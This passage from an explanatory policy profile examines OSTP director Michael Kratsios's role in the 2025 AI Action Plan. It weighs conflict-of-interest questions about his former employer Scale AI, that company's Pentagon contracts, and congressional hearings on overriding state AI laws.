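In the 2025 sample, all 15 new employees and 13 of 15 existing ones filed their disclosures on time, and the inspectors found no unaddressed conflicts. They closed their recommendation on the subject. The worst lapses came in Biden's last year as president, before Kratsios arrived. As head of the office, Kratsios can claim some credit for the improvement, though the inspectors did not attribute it to him.

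Two recommendations on training remained unresolved. OSTP had not given its most senior Senate-confirmed officials live ethics training in 2024, and only four of eight new part-time advisers had received their initial training. The inspectors sampled the office's paperwork and did not report whether Kratsios had sold his Scale stake on time.

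## The AI Action Plan and the question of industry influence, 2025–2026

The recusal rules left Kratsios free to write broad policy such as the AI Action Plan, even in his first year back in government. Trump ordered the plan on January 23, 2025, two months before the Senate confirmed Kratsios, and gave his advisers 180 days to produce it. CSET, a technology policy center at Georgetown University, names the plan's three authors as Kratsios, Sacks and Marco Rubio, who was both secretary of state and acting national security adviser.

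On February 6, OSTP asked the public for ideas for the AI Action Plan through the National Science Foundation's *Request for Information* (2025). The comment period closed on March 15, and the White House (2025) published the more than 10,000 responses in April. The deadline passed ten days before Kratsios's confirmation, so he did not run this stage as director, though he may have influenced it as the nominee. He then led OSTP for the four months before the plan came out on July 23. The plan is 23 pages long and recommends about 90 actions.

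Kratsios co-wrote the AI Action Plan and was its main coordinator, but attributing any particular passage to him would be guesswork. According to the House Science Committee (2026), OSTP coordinated the plan. In *Advancing America's AI Action Plan*, Kratsios (2026) told the committee that he and his team were coordinating its execution across the federal government. Sacks and Rubio had no comparable role in the follow-up he described. In the White House (2025) announcement, Sacks talked about protecting workers and avoiding "Orwellian uses of AI", while Rubio talked about economic and national security, but these statements are poor evidence of who drafted what. Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, also helped shape the plan, according to Constantin (2026) in *Trump's top AI adviser Sriram Krishnan is stepping down*.

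### The three pillars

The AI Action Plan groups its recommendations under three pillars: innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. Trump signed three executive orders on the day of publication, one for each pillar.

The first pillar is largely about removing rules and getting more people to use AI. Its main actions, as they appear in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), a copy of the text, include:

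- OSTP would ask businesses and the public which federal regulations hinder AI.
- Agencies would consider a state's "AI regulatory climate" before giving it AI-related money.
- The government would buy large language models only from developers whose systems are "free from top-down ideological bias".
- Regulators would set up sandboxes, in which companies can try out AI products under relaxed rules.
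- Science agencies would build better datasets, study how to evaluate AI models, and fund research into why the models behave as they do.
- Civilian agencies and the military would use more AI.

The infrastructure pillar covers faster permits for data centers, more electricity, and training for the skilled trades. The permitting plan included changes to Clean Water Act rules. At a hearing on September 10, 2025, Senator Tammy Baldwin of Wisconsin asked Kratsios how the Great Lakes would be protected. He replied that the public could comment on any new rule, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's printed record of the hearing, *AI've Got a Plan* (2026).

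Under the third pillar, the government would help American companies sell allies a complete "stack" of chips, models and applications. Kratsios told the senators this was probably one of the plan's most important actions. As chief technology officer, he had spent much of his time warning other governments about the Chinese telecom company Huawei. He said the United States had lacked competitive products to offer then but had them now.

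The plan has no legal force of its own. Kratsios described it as a set of recommended policy actions, and much of its effect depends on the agencies that carry it out.

### Scale's requests

Scale AI published a summary of the comment it sent to OSTP. The company wanted the government to use much more AI, arguing that Washington had fallen behind China in using it. It also asked for allies to have full access to American technology, for rules that encourage innovation but keep "proper guardrails", and for a workforce trained to build and evaluate AI. It recommended reviewing existing export controls before adding new ones, and strengthening enforcement.

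Scale's chief executive told a House committee in April 2025 that China led on data (Wang, 2025). The Japan Times reported that he also asked for a "national AI data reserve", enough power for data centers, and no onerous patchwork of state rules.

Two days after the plan came out, Scale AI welcomed it in a blog post, *The U.S. AI Action Plan* (2025), and said many of the plan's pillars "closely reflect" the company's recommendations. But a company that wants federal business has a reason to stress its agreement with the White House. Many others had also asked for similar things, including the technology policy think tank ITIF (2025) and the companies covered in PYMNTS's *What Amazon, Meta, Uber, Anthropic and Others Want*.

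| Subject | What Scale wanted | What the plan contains | Who else wanted something similar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | A national AI data reserve | Quality standards for scientific data; secure access to restricted federal data | ITIF, which proposed a national data foundation |
| Model evaluation | Workers with the skills to evaluate AI | Guidelines for agencies, measurement research and testbeds | ITIF |
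| Government and military use | Faster adoption | Sections on adoption across government and in the Defense Department | ITIF, which wanted simpler procurement |
| Exports | Full access for allies | Export packages for allies | ITIF |
| State rules | No onerous patchwork | Less AI money for states with burdensome rules | Large technology companies, according to PYMNTS |

The plan's data section only loosely matches what Wang wanted, which was a national data reserve. The section mostly covers data for biology, chemistry, materials science and other research fields, and access to government statistics. Scale could sell services for such projects, but so could many other companies.

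Kratsios's time at Scale is most likely to have mattered in policy on AI evaluation. While working at Scale, which sold AI testing, he had urged Congress to base regulation on testing. At the September hearing, he said that the science of model evaluation was his "number one priority" for NIST. Scale was well placed to benefit because it had already worked with NIST's AI center on evaluation criteria and served as a voluntary testing platform for companies that build models.

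However, the same policy could reduce Scale's business. The plan called for guidelines to help agencies conduct "their own evaluations", and Kratsios wanted NIST to develop standard methods that anyone could use. Agencies with good public methods might need fewer outside testers, or they might test more and hire Scale to help. The idea also had support from both parties. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, had led a House task force on AI with a Democrat, Ted Lieu. He told Kratsios in January 2026 that many of the task force's 89 recommendations matched the plan, including the one on evaluations, according to Lima-Strong (2026), in *Transcript*.

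Kratsios had backed much of the rest before he worked for Scale. The first Trump administration's AI policy included light regulation and more use of AI by federal agencies. He told the senators that his support for sandboxes came from a first-term program for drones, which had produced the data for a new rule on flights beyond the operator's sight.

The plan drew more than 10,000 comments and contains about 90 actions, so almost any AI company could find some of its wishes in it. Good evidence of influence would be an unusual request in the plan that only Scale had made, or a draft that changed after a conversation with the company. None of the matches in the table is of that kind, but they don't rule out influence either. Nearly four years of selling AI to the government could have made Kratsios surer that the government should buy more of it, even if no one at Scale contacted him. Comparing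 documents cannot detect that sort of influence.

### Scale's contracts since January 2025

Scale has continued to win military work. The Washington Times (2025) reported on March 5, almost three weeks before Kratsios's confirmation, that the company would supply AI agents for Thunderforge, a Pentagon program for war games and planning. Kratsios oversaw the Defense Innovation Unit, which runs the program, in 2020.

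The largest deal followed in September. Axios' *Scale AI strikes deal with Pentagon* (2025) reported a five-year agreement with the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, under which the department could spend up to $100 million. It initially committed $40.7 million for a first project to prepare its data for AI.

In May 2026 the same office raised the ceiling to $500 million, according to *Scale AI Expands Pentagon AI Partnership to $500 Million* (Harris, 2026), an announcement by Scale's head of defense. Harris wrote that demand had exceeded the original limit and that customers included parts of the Army, Navy and Marine Corps, but did not give a new total for money committed. Any part of the department can start a project under the agreement without holding another competition, which saves time but gives Scale's rivals fewer chances to bid for the work.

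The Revolving Door Project gives a much smaller figure of $12.3 million, for seven Defense Department contracts in Trump's second term as of July 2026. The September deal alone was worth more than three times as much. The most likely explanation is that the group counted only ordinary contracts, which would exclude the September deal because it is an "other transaction" agreement, a more flexible arrangement that the Pentagon uses to avoid slow procurement rules. The group may also have counted only money formally set aside so far. Neither the $12.3 million nor the $500 million is a good measure of what Scale has earned from the Pentagon.

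Neither announcement connects OSTP to the agreement. OSTP does not buy the Pentagon's software, and the Revolving Door Project does not accuse Kratsios of helping Scale win an award. The company had also won a $250 million federal contract under President Biden, so it could get large deals without a former executive in the White House. Kratsios's one-year recusal from Scale's contracts was still in effect when the Pentagon signed the September agreement, but it had ended by the time of the May expansion.

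### Criticism and the case for industry experience

The Revolving Door Project complains more broadly that Kratsios has brought the industry into government with him. He and Sacks chair the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, which the group says consists almost entirely of executives who have invested in AI projects and venture capitalists with stakes in AI startups. The group also credits Kratsios with leading Tech Force, a program to place about 1,000 technologists, including employees of Amazon, Google, Meta, OpenAI and Palantir, in federal agencies for two years.

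This criticism is stronger than the one about Scale's contracts because it does not depend on a secret favor. A council of AI investors could sincerely give advice that suits its members' interests. Tech Force also carries the other revolving-door risk, since its engineers may hope to return to their old companies.

In September 2025, OSTP carried out one of its tasks under the plan by asking the public which regulations hinder AI. *OSTP's Misguided Effort to Deregulate AI* (Khosla, Fisher and Randolph, 2025) called this "precisely the wrong question" at a time of growing concern about unregulated AI, and a break with the office's tradition of scientific advice. In a collection of responses published by Brookings, Raj Korpan argued that the administration was "gutting" the National Science Foundation while relying on it to carry out much of the plan. The cuts Korpan described are hard to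 explain as a favor to industry, since AI companies benefit from the research and graduates that the foundation pays for.

Supporters see Kratsios's background as a qualification. Obernolte introduced him at the January hearing as someone who had "invested in, advised, and built technology companies in Silicon Valley", without mentioning Scale. Bernie Moreno, an Ohio Republican who had built a technology company, argued in September that America's real advantage over China was its private sector. Kratsios agreed and called this one of the "underpinning philosophies of the entire plan". Moreno also said that the government's computer technology was stuck in the early 1990s, and asked how companies, including small ones, could get contracts to modernize it. Kratsios described faster security approvals and a Pentagon marketplace where any command can hire AI suppliers already cleared for the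 work.

A career scientist might not have known those details, which make it easier for an official to fix a slow procurement system. But Scale and its competitors also want easier procurement. Kratsios's experience both makes him useful and worries his critics, and neither side has shown how his decisions would have differed without it. The R Street Institute's *Trump AI Action Plan Charts Pro-Innovation Path Forward to Beat China* offers a different defense, describing the plan as a product of the public comments. Anyone could submit comments, although companies and trade groups usually have more staff to write them and follow up.

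### Regulation and state laws

At the September hearing, Ted Cruz of Texas asked Kratsios whether the administration wanted federal law to override state AI laws such as those in California and Colorado. Kratsios called a patchwork of state rules "anti-innovation" and said he wanted to work with Congress on overriding them. He argued that the patchwork helped the largest companies, which have "armies of lawyers" to deal with it.

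This argument has some merit, since a small company can't spread its legal costs over as many customers. But large technology companies also asked for uniform rules in their comments on the plan. They may simply dislike these costs, even if the costs hurt their smaller rivals more. Their support suggests that overriding state laws would not hurt Big Tech much.

Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, asked who would decide which state laws were too restrictive for a state to receive AI money. Kratsios said that the agencies would, and that he deferred to their secretaries. Peters then asked him to promise that Michigan would not lose money over its laws against AI-generated sexual exploitation and political deepfakes. Kratsios did not, saying he had no control over agencies' budgets. He described his powers fairly, but states still did not know which laws might cost them money.

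John Hickenlooper of Colorado suggested a national law requiring impact assessments and disclosure to users. Kratsios said he had long favored rules for particular uses and sectors. He argued that a medical diagnostic and a self-driving car need different rules, and that existing regulators could write them. He took the same position in the first term and at Scale. This approach is weaker on problems that cut across sectors. When Hickenlooper raised one of these, the labeling of AI-generated content, Kratsios supported more research on identifying it but did not endorse a rule.

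Cruz also announced a bill to create an AI sandbox program within OSTP that would let companies request two-year waivers from federal regulations. Kratsios supported sandboxes but told Maria Cantwell that the agencies should decide individual cases. Who grants the waivers also matters for conflicts of interest, because a waiver for one company could help a former employer much more directly than a national strategy could.

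No senator mentioned Scale during the hearing. The sharpest questions about favoritism concerned Elon Musk's xAI, whose chatbot Grok had produced antisemitic content. Jacky Rosen of Nevada cited a report that the White House had pressed the government's purchasing agency to approve Grok. Kratsios told her the administration would follow Trump's order to buy only accurate, "truth seeking" models.

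In December 2025, Trump went further on state laws with an executive order that directed the Justice Department to sue states over their AI rules and threatened to withhold federal broadband money. At the House hearing on January 14, 2026, Zoe Lofgren, a California Democrat, called the order unconstitutional and said the administration was blocking the states while Congress had passed nothing to replace their laws. Kratsios defended the order by repeating his earlier argument that a patchwork of state laws favored "deep-pocketed" companies. When Lofgren asked whether agencies were still paying for Grok after it had generated sexual images of people without their consent, he said he had not been personally involved in that purchase.

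### Kratsios's place in AI policy in 2026

Much of Kratsios's later work has been on AI for science. In November 2025 he helped introduce the Genesis Mission, in which the Department of Energy and its national laboratories use federal datasets and supercomputers to train AI models for research. When OSTP asked for ideas on speeding up American science, partly to inform the mission, Scale AI sent a response that described its experience developing and evaluating AI systems. As with the Action Plan, submitting a comment is not evidence of special access.

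Other officials took over policy on the most advanced models. Krishnan announced in June 2026 that he was leaving the White House. In October Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of AI policy as head of a "Super Intelligence Force" that also included Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). Scott Kupor, who ran the federal personnel office and had also come from Silicon Valley, was co-chair. The group had 120 days to do its work.

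*Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) described two camps within the administration. Bessent and Susie Wiles, Trump's chief of staff, had quietly encouraged some oversight, including the Commerce Department's voluntary reviews of new models. Sacks and Emil Michael of the Pentagon worried that regulation would slow development or reduce competition. Curi did not mention Kratsios.

When Wiles was no longer chief of staff, The Information's *White House Moves to Fill 'Void' on AI and Cyber Policy* described her as the White House's "undisputed AI wrangler" for the previous eight months. By then, the White House was trying to fill the gap that staff changes had left.

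Kratsios was still OSTP director in July 2026, when the Revolving Door Project published its profile. The later reports suggest that he had less say over frontier models than Wiles, Bessent or Clayton. But they focus on the task force and the White House staff, and may miss a good deal of OSTP's work.
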